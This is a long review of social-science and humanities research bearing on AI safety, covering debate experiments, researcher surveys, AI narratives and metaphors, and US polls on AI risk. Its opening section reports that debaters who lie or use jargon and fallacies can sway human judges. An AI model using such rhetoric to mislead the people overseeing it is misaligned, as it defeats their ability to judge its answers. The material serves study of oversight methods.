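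Whether debate between AI systems helps a human judge reach the right answer depends on the judge. People who drop a prejudice once a debater points it out will judge better with debate, but those who like having the prejudice confirmed will reward the system that confirms it, and training will then make the systems better at confirming it. The 2018 proposal had modelled judges as free of error. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would work above some threshold of human ability and fail below it, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

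AI systems could not yet hold such a debate, so they proposed that people play all the parts. They had already tried this informally. In one game, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. One debater lied about it, and each could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. But the judge could also catch the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details quickly. An AI system might not struggle, so an experiment with human liars could make debate look safe when it isn't. In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding.

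Irving and Askell thought that machine learning researchers lacked the training to design such experiments well. They wanted social scientists to find out how good untrained people are at judging, whether practice or teamwork improves them, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. Their model was research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals. The fields they named ranged from experimental psychology to law but did not include history or sociology.

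OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company would hire social scientists to work on AI safety full time. Later experiments at OpenAI and elsewhere had mixed results. In two earlier studies cited by *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. The 2023 paper reported more encouraging results.

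By 2026, AI systems could do the debating themselves. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used tricks such as needless jargon or logical fallacies, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers gave the tricks to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, so the shift did not depend on which side was right. They kept only debates in which the tricks had swayed at least one AI judge, so everyday rhetoric may have less effect. The weakness they found is close to the one Irving and Askell had feared, and measuring it required an experiment on people.

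### What AI researchers think of studying people

Such experiments remain rare in AI safety. The most direct evidence on why comes from *Studying People to Study AI*, for which Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (such as psychology and social science), 25 governance work, and 10 normative work (philosophy and ethical theory).

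The survey was about "human research", which Bo and colleagues define as collecting data directly from people through experiments, interviews, surveys or fieldwork. This definition includes a psychologist's user tests but not a historian's archival work or a philosopher's arguments, so the results are much more relevant to the social sciences than to the humanities. Bo and colleagues also left the normative group out of their statistical tests because ten people were too few.

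Every group saw more value in human research than its current practice reflected. Sociotechnical researchers did the most of it and were the most interested in doing it, well ahead of technical and governance researchers on both counts. To compare the groups on the same problems, Bo and colleagues described four dangers: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. Respondents rated how useful several methods were for each danger on a five-point scale. Some methods involved studying or consulting people, and others relied on computer tests or technical fixes.

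Using a fitted model, Bo and colleagues estimate that sociotechnical researchers prefer the human methods by 0.74 points when a serious danger already exists. The preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, although the difference for governance researchers could be chance. It was also 0.33 points smaller when the danger lay in the future. If we add these estimates, technical researchers see almost no advantage in human methods when the danger is extinction (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09 points).

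For extinction risk, the only methods involving people that respondents could rate were interviews with teams that had deployed powerful AI and tests by expert attackers. The survey did not ask about studies of whether the public understands warnings about this risk, so it doesn't show what respondents think of research on communication.

Technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did, even though 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. One interviewee with a normative background said it was hard to get access to the experts on human-centred AI.

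The barriers people named were mostly practical. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Career worries averaged only 0.93. The groups differed more over knowing how to do the research. Uncertainty about how to conduct human research averaged 1.9 among both technical and governance researchers, compared with 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers. Technical researchers also had more trouble with ethics approval (1.6 compared with 0.67).

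The interviews explain some of these numbers. One researcher had a complete plan for a study of how people's brains respond to AI, but lost the grant and could not find the $300,000 the study would cost. Another estimated that a purely computational paper would cost under $1,000. A doctoral student's supervisor cared only about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, so the student planned to include social questions in a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because they feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Career worries scored low on average, but they were decisive for a few people.

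Some of the reluctance comes from doubts about the quality of the research. Several interviewees thought that existing experiments on people and AI were badly designed, and one technical researcher suspected that interviews are easier to manipulate than numbers. By that standard, even Wynne's interviews with the Cumbrian farmers would look weak. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to a study to make it look valid.

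The sample leans towards people who already like working across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, which people who dislike such work are less likely to attend. The interviewees had also volunteered a second time, to be interviewed. About 91% of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven of the 93 worked in industry, where much of the most influential research takes place. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research themselves, suspect that the real gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers is wider than the one they measured. That is plausible, because the sceptics who stayed away were probably technical, but the survey cannot confirm it. The mix of respondents also doesn't show how common each discipline is in the field, since the researchers sought out extra people from groups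 with too few respondents.

### Safety, ethics and four ways of dealing with the split

AI safety and AI ethics grew out of different concerns. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety to writers on existential risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to the problem of making systems do what people intend. AI ethics has older roots in the study of technology and society, and gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible harm. AI ethics researchers interview the people affected, or involve them in design, more often than AI safety researchers do.

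AI ethics and AI safety researchers can study the same thing for different reasons. For example, both want to know why an AI system reached a decision, but an ethics researcher may ask whether someone refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher may want to look inside the model to monitor and control it. Critics on the ethics side also object to AI safety's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and say these ties exclude outsiders.

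Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose counts of papers showed how rarely the fields engage with each other, describe four ways of dealing with the split. They used a language model to rate each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both. The four ways correspond to the combinations of high and low scores on these two scales.

| Approach | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Danger | Papers |
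|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Exposes hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Stay out of the dispute | Frees time for concrete work | Caricatures go unchallenged | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences and coalitions without discussing differences | A united front towards regulators | Problems that concern both fields get missed | 72 |
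| Critical bridging | State disagreements openly and work together on shared problems | Joint tests and standards | Compromise may weaken either side's demands | 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging for shared problems, but accept that the other approaches are sometimes appropriate. One shared problem is that safeguards can conflict. For example, methods for stopping language models from producing toxic speech have also made them treat marginalised groups less fairly. A safety team will miss this if it measures only toxicity, and ethics researchers who look only at fairness may not see why the safeguard was added.

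About 1.5% of ethics papers confronted the safety field, more than four times the share of safety papers that confronted ethics. Safety papers more often mentioned ethics, usually in passing. The 91 papers that confronted or bridged the divide were largely about values, such as whose preferences an AI system should follow. None of them dealt with making models robust against attack, a topic of about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

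Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their count of disengaged papers includes any paper with low scores. An engineer who writes about noisy camera images has no particular reason to discuss injustice and may not have refused anything. The scores are also rough. When the researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the language model's scores. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher agreement isn't an independent check.

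Papers also cannot show why the fields keep apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the tension may come from the disciplines each field draws on rather than from moral disagreement. They leave that question, the role of money, and the prospects for bringing the two communities together to sociologists and anthropologists. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at the shared conference "the safety groups have money and presence".

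### Doing AI Differently

Most of the social science described so far treats people as research subjects or judges. Doing AI Differently, a programme that the Edinburgh Futures Institute promotes, would instead make humanities scholars designers of AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, leads the programme with the University of Edinburgh and the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, and Drew Hemment directs it.

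The Alan Turing Institute's programme *Doing AI Differently* argues chiefly that AI has taken a "qualitative turn". According to its web page, early systems produced mostly numbers, whereas current ones produce text, images and code that resemble human cultural artefacts. Literary scholars and historians are trained to interpret such things. The programme also objects that a few similar designs underlie most AI, so any bias in them spreads to many products. It wants systems that can present several valid readings of a question instead of a single answer.

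The claim about artefacts is a good reason to have these scholars evaluate what AI produces. A historian will notice when a chatbot's summary of a famine repeats one government's version of it, which an engineer may miss. The claim is a weaker reason to have them design the underlying technology, since being able to explain what is wrong with a system's output does not necessarily mean being able to build a better system. The University of Edinburgh's *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI* cites social media, whose designers counted likes and shares and ignored what people were saying. This is a fair warning about measuring the wrong thing, but the paper blames the platforms' business models as well as their choice of staff, and hiring humanities scholars would not have changed those models.

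The programme held a workshop in London in March 2025 with people from 62 organisations. In July it published *Doing AI Differently*, a 49-page white paper with more than 50 authors. The British and Canadian research councils then announced £1 million for four projects, an average of £250,000 each, which is roughly what the unfunded brain study would have cost. The funding was open to teams from Britain, Canada and the United States, which would form at a facilitated workshop.

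One of the programme's stated aims is to run pilots that demonstrate technical advances driven by the humanities. A successful pilot would be much better evidence that the humanities can drive such advances than another statement of principle. By autumn 2025, however, the programme's main products were the white paper, a policy note and an account of how the participants had worked together, all of which set out what it hopes to do.

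### Do AI companies hire from the humanities?

The University of Edinburgh article also says that the Chinese company DeepSeek hired humanists to develop its models, and presents this as a sign that the industry is starting to value the humanities. The historian Chloe Northrop is more sceptical. In February 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told ABC News that studying the humanities is "more important than ever". Northrop looked at the company's careers page and found dozens of openings for engineers and machine learning researchers, but none that explicitly asked for training in English, history or philosophy.

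In *The Humanities Paradox in AI*, written for the North American Conference on British Studies, Northrop criticizes Amodei for praising communication skills, curiosity and emotional intelligence rather than historians' more specific expertise, which includes working out what happened from incomplete and conflicting evidence. Northrop argues that employers who want only pleasant, articulate people can find them in any department. Northrop concedes that few humanities graduates apply to AI companies and that many lack the technical fluency to work with engineers, but replies that students have little reason to acquire that fluency while the jobs do not exist.

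Vacancy data fit this picture. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the companies' open roles in early March. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research of every kind made up 12% and 7%. But Denain and Hutcheson point out that vacancies are a poor guide to who already works at a company. Searching a careers page for "philosophy" would also miss a philosopher recruited privately or under a title such as "researcher".

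Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), from a news site for the profession, listed four philosophers at Anthropic in March. In July it added a fifth, Harvey Lederman, who was joining to work on "alignment and character". The Anthropic list includes Amanda Askell, co-author of the 2019 appeal for social scientists. The site also listed five philosophers at Google DeepMind, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of the four approaches. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

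Northrop's complaint is now out of date for philosophy, at least at these two companies. It still looks right for history and literature, since none of the companies has announced anything similar for those fields. Few philosophers do this work, and some of it is casual. One philosopher commented under the Daily Nous list about doing "light consultancy" for AI firms, which meant giving a model moral dilemmas and grading its arguments. Another commenter, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, found that most suitable jobs required programming.

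News coverage makes the hiring of philosophers by AI companies look like a larger trend than it is. *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (University of Richmond, 2026) and the interview *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) both rely on the same article in *The Economist*, so they do not count as separate evidence. The Richmond piece repeats the article's statistic that philosophy graduates in the United States had lower unemployment than computer science graduates in 2024, but a few dozen jobs at AI companies could not have changed a national rate.

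The Week reported that OpenAI employed the "hundreds of moral philosophers" Sam Altman mentioned when it designed ChatGPT's rules, but Moneywise's *Don't learn to code! AI will take your job* says that OpenAI consulted them. The difference matters because someone who answers a few questions for a company has far less influence than someone who works there every day.

Among the social sciences, economics gets the most visible support. Anthropic has an economics team that tracks how people use AI at work, and in June 2026 it pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). The pledge is more than a hundred times the budget of the four British and Canadian humanities projects. This focus on economics is consistent with Sloane and Moss's observation that technologists prefer social scientists who work with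 numbers.

Anthropic also does some qualitative work. Its *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and uses the findings to change the company's models. In March 2026 the company published a study of what nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot hope for and fear from AI, a sample no university department could easily match. But all the participants had chosen to use the chatbot and to talk about it, so their fears may differ from those of people who avoid AI.

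Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience in September that his team was trying to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests. The team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). His team can see data that outside economists cannot, but it works for the company whose decisions it is assessing. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that people trust research from AI companies too readily because they assume the best scientists must know what they are talking about.

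## Stories, metaphors and headlines about AI

AI companies have announced few jobs for literary scholars or historians, but researchers using the methods of those fields have learned a lot about how people talk about AI. They study which stories keep coming up, who tells them, and what the wording leads listeners to expect. They now use language models for much of the reading, so a small team can cover thousands of articles.

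### How to study a story

Much of this research is content analysis. Researchers choose a set of texts, such as every article about AI in twelve newspapers, and write rules for sorting them. They might count an article as cautionary if its main lesson concerns harm or regulation. Two people sort the same sample separately, and if they often disagree, the rules are too vague and need rewriting. People or a language model then sort the rest, and the researchers count the results. In interview studies, researchers instead ask people which stories they have noticed and group the answers by theme.

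Neither method shows what readers come to believe. A newspaper could run many articles about killer robots without alarming anyone, or run them because its readers were already alarmed. *From tools to thieves* (2025) studies the audience more directly by analysing the metaphors that members of the public use for AI.

### The stories that scholars found missing

In the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the British researchers Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and education. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports that the scholars thought the common stories about AI were too extreme. In the hopeful ones, AI solved all the world's problems or had magical powers. In the frightening ones, it surpassed human intelligence and took over, or it threatened people's jobs and safety. The scholars blamed science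 fiction, the media and big technology companies. One wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*, in which a likeable robot cleans up after humanity, instead of *The Terminator*.

They wanted more stories about the ordinary work that AI already did in factories, on farms and in sorting the post. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," one admitted. They also wanted to hear what people hope for from AI, and to hear from more kinds of people. One scholar with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars, while the scholar's partner hated the idea.

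Chubb and colleagues say they studied scholars' opinions of the stories, not the stories themselves, so "dominant" here means dominant in the view of 25 academics. The academics also wanted more realistic stories, which are hard to write when the technology changes so fast. One scientist called the threats to jobs and to humanity "completely untrue, broadly", because AI could only do narrow tasks. AI systems now do skilled work in many fields, so a journalist who had relied on this view in 2020 would have left readers badly prepared.

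### Strong and weak narratives

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, divided the stories differently. Strong narratives give AI humanlike or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or superintelligence. Weak narratives, named for the limited AI they describe, are about existing systems such as voice assistants and translation software, and their effects on people's lives. Bory and colleagues argue that weak narratives matter more to users.

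Both weak and strong narratives can be fictional or about real systems. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* is a weak narrative because its plot depends on a voice assistant much like those people already own. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine told a strong narrative about a real system in 2022, when he announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

*WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) uses the distinction to sort every explicit mention of AI in eight World Health Organization reports on future technology, published between 2021 and 2024. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they helped justify the urgency of the exercise. The rest of the reports dealt with particular uses of AI in health care and problems such as poor data and bias, so the extremes that annoyed the 25 scholars evidently do not dominate everywhere.

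However, the distinction between strong and weak AI narratives is dated. Bory and colleagues based it on the claim that all existing AI is narrow, like a chess program, but a current model that can write software, translate a contract and discuss a diagnosis does not fit that description. They also put existential risk in the same category as machine consciousness, although a system would not need to be conscious to escape human control. They want weak narratives at the centre of public debate, but whether they belong there depends on how likely the strong ones are to come true, and classifying stories cannot establish that.

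### What newspapers print

Newspapers in some regions tell more cautionary stories about AI than those in others. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models each wrote the moral of every article in one sentence, then reduced it to two or three keywords. Human raters judged 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's to be at least moderately relevant.

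Words such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism" were more typical of the North American articles, and "progress" and "cooperation" were less so. To check whether this negativity was specific to AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were mainly about something else. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. For articles on other subjects, the figures were 41% in North America and 15–25% elsewhere, so North American coverage was more negative in general, and slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

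Piper and Pearman also adjusted for tone, which reduced North America's lead in cautionary morals from 15 percentage points to 5. This result is weaker evidence, because an article will often count as negative simply because it warns about AI, so the adjustment may remove some of the caution they wanted to measure.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to find 12,385 online articles from six countries that described harm from AI, and to sort the harms into seven categories. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Only 20% covered failures of AI systems themselves, a category that ranges from unreliable chatbots to human extinction. In these articles, at least, coverage of existential risk had not displaced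 coverage of immediate harms.

American outlets on the left and right often reported the same category of harm but meant different things by it. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from the outlets furthest to the right and 25% from those furthest to the left. Outlets on the right reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour. Outlets on the left reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour and that police had wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman because of a facial recognition error.

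Allaham and colleagues report that, in coverage of AI failures, outlets on the left tended to discuss weak safeguards, while those on the right tended to discuss extinction and loss of control. They support this contrast with examples rather than counts, and the outlets furthest to the right supplied under 6% of the American articles. They could also download fewer than a fifth of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. The study therefore gives campaigners only weak evidence that conservative readers are a natural audience for warnings about existential risk.

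### How a metaphor brings a policy with it

A politician who calls AI a weapon also suggests what governments should do about it. The legal researcher Matthijs Maas listed 55 such comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), from "stochastic parrot" to "the new electricity", and described how they influence law.

People understand new things by comparing them with familiar ones, which usually come with their own laws, agencies and experts. The American military, for example, described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this language helped to justify creating US Cyber Command, because armed forces need an organisation to fight in each domain.

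Courts also reason about AI by comparison. An American law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot makes a false and damaging statement about someone and the judge compares it to a search engine, the company may be protected. If the judge decides that the chatbot created the content, the company may have to pay damages. A comparison can also make lawmakers overlook dangers. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives Maas's example of calling AI a "product", which suggests consumer safety rules and draws attention away from dangers that arise during development, before a company has anything to sell.

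Metaphors alone do not determine which policies people support. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some people read descriptions of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read the "virus" version were keener on policies that resembled public health measures, but most of them still preferred law-and-order policies.

### Weapon, tool, species or race

Maas's list includes "weapon" and "tool". It doesn't include "new species", but it has the similar terms "organism", "alien" and "next evolutionary stage". A race appears only as one of the worries that follow from comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Maas notes what each comparison emphasises to policymakers, and the blind spots and remedies below are inferred from those notes.

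| AI as… | What people notice | What they may overlook | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Misuse by armies and terrorists; spread to more countries | Everyday uses; accidents that nobody intended | Arms control, licences, secrecy |
| A tool | Reliability; the choices of makers and users | Systems that act in ways nobody chose | Product standards, training, liability |
| A new species | AI with goals of its own; loss of human control | The companies that build it and profit from it | Containment, a halt to development, perhaps rights for AI |
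| A race | Rival countries and firms; the cost of being slow | Dangers to every competitor; the option of agreeing to slow down | Subsidies, export controls, lighter regulation |

The weapon metaphor works well for misuse, because somebody has to decide to fire a weapon, but less well for loss of control, where nobody makes that decision. The metaphor also leads people to opposite policies. The bibliography of *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists both a report on a proposed Manhattan Project for AI and a paper on whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A critic quoted by Making Science Public (2024), a blog about the language of science, objected that "nuke-inspired regulation" would not stop people building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition.

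People who work on AI disagree about whether it is a passive tool or something more like a mind. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found this to be one of three main debates in 371,312 newspaper articles, nearly 1.4 million tweets, and 57 interviews conducted with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One interviewee had served on a large international organisation's ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard. Some members wanted to treat AI as a moral agent, but the interviewee thought the "bad guy" could only be the person who gave the order.

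The great advantage of calling AI a tool is that it keeps the blame on people. But developers now build systems that work towards a goal through many steps without further instructions, and the person who gave the original instructions may be horrified by the result. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy towards goals that people have set, but has no humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. The term is ugly, but more accurate than "tool" or "species".

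The species metaphor makes loss of control easy to picture, since humans have wiped out other species without hating them. It also encourages people to assume that AI has an animal's drives, such as a will to survive, though whether it does is disputed. The European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA (2021), warned that describing machines as "like humans" tempts people to blame the machine instead of the organisation that misused it. The panel also thought this description made people and machines seem like competitors for the same work, when they could do different parts of it. Researchers have since tested experimentally whether describing AI in human terms affects readers.

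Calling AI development a race is the most dangerous of the four metaphors for anyone worried about extinction, because it makes every safety rule sound like a delay. A race has a winner, but the first company to build a system it cannot control would harm its own country along with everyone else. The rivalry is real, though, so communicators who avoid the word "race" still have to explain what happens if one country slows down and another does not.

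### Where optimists and pessimists part

Arguments over metaphors often conceal a more specific disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised the following September, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify that disagreement by studying the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others. They used nearly all of its first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

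Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. When an argument needed a premise the guest had not stated, the models supplied it.

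The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems will block bad ones, much as filters block spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software that never has a bug. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safeguards can keep pace with the technology and whether humanity could recover if those safeguards failed.

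Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion on a subject with every pessimistic one by a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 82% of them contradictory. They used the models to look for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that would remain even if the guests resolved all the others. On average, 40% of the roots were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were facts and 11% were values. The main disagreement was over whether engineers design AI, and can therefore control it, or whether its abilities emerge in ways they cannot foresee. This roughly matches the contrast between AI as a tool and AI as a species, but in a form that researchers can investigate.

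On jobs, nearly half of the roots were forecasts, mainly about whether AI will create new work as earlier machines did. On human relationships, only 26% of pairs contradicted each other. Values and definitions seemed to matter more there, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thought real human contact was better than AI companions, but he did not dispute evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who builds them, that they reduce loneliness.

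If the same pattern holds among the public, communicators should explain why safeguards might fail instead of dwelling on how terrible extinction would be. But the pattern was found among podcast guests, and knowing the source of a disagreement does not resolve it. Koçak and colleagues cite a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk talked for months and barely moved closer to agreement.

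The method has weaknesses as well. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that exercise did not check how the models compared one guest with another. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so there are far fewer than 9,182 independent observations, though the statistical tests account for this. The study also compared guests only when they were discussing the same subject, so it would never pair someone who fears extinction with someone who thinks biased software deserves the attention instead. Their disagreement may have much more to do with values.

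## Opinion polls of experts and the public

To measure how far experts and the public differ, a pollster has to ask both groups the same questions at about the same time. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did this for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. The results cast doubt on the assumption that experts are alarmed about AI and everybody else is complacent.

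### Pew's two surveys

In August 2024, Pew questioned 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Between August and October, it put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts. There is no definitive list of AI experts, so Pew made its own from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Pew looked up email addresses for those living in the United States and asked them to confirm that their work involved AI.

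| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
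| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in my own life | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

Experts and the public disagree widely about whether AI will be good for the country, but they worry about false information and bias to almost the same degree. They also agree about regulation and personal control, so an expert who is optimistic about AI may still want the government to do more to regulate it.

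On some questions the experts were more pessimistic than the public. 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, although fewer than half of either group did.

Pew weighted its public sample to match the American population, but it had no reliable figures on the population of AI experts with which to weight its expert sample, so the expert results describe only the people who replied. The mix of respondents matters because 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. If men and women had replied in equal numbers, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Men in the public sample were also more optimistic than women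 (22% compared with 12%), but less optimistic than the female experts.

One reason so many warnings of extinction come from experts, despite these poll results, is that the word "expert" covers very different people. In Pew's survey, someone who had given a talk on business uses of AI counted as much as someone who had spent a career studying loss of control of AI. The scientists who sign open letters about extinction may be a small part of such a sample.

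A general question about positive effects is also a poor way to detect fear of an unlikely catastrophe. An expert who sees a 90% chance that AI transforms medicine and a 10% chance that it kills everyone might answer "somewhat positive", because the good outcome is likelier. By Price's rule, the same expert should be very worried. Pew's figures therefore don't show that experts dismiss existential risk, though they show that the public was already uneasy about AI, more so than most of the people who work on it.

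### American opinion in 2026

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% were more concerned in June 2026, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned.

Almost all of the rise in concern over the past five years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the figure went from 38% to 52%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the 2022 survey began, so any effect on opinion would mostly appear in the 2023 figure. Since then, the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and the 2026 survey has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

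Although this total held steady, the views of different groups changed greatly in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each group that was more concerned than excited. The party figures count independents with the party they lean towards. Those for 2023 come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and those for 2026 come from Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

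| Group | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 52% |
| Democrats | 46% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 49% |
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% |

In three years, Democrats and Republicans swapped places in how worried they were about AI, and people under 30 went from the least worried age group to the second most worried. A campaigner who looked only at the overall figure would have missed both changes. Fear of job losses has grown more generally, with 71% of adults now expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

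Pollsters asked more directly about loss of control that autumn. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, raised both jobs and loss of control when he told the reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and also brought up *The Terminator*.

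Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

The 73% figure comes from a question about whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be somewhat concerned. The question also did not specify how AI would threaten survival, and some of the 73% were probably thinking of people with AI weapons rather than machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

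Both polls came out during a month of heavy news about AI risk, including Coxon's resignation, so they may have caught a temporary peak. However, answers to Quinnipiac's more general question hardly changed between March, when 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and September, when 53% did.

All these figures measure worry, not salience, because the pollsters brought up AI themselves.

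### How the question changes the answer

Roser, who founded the data website Our World in Data, compared five recent American polls to see how much the wording matters. All five used random samples and found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the question. In Pew's survey, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of less than two to one.

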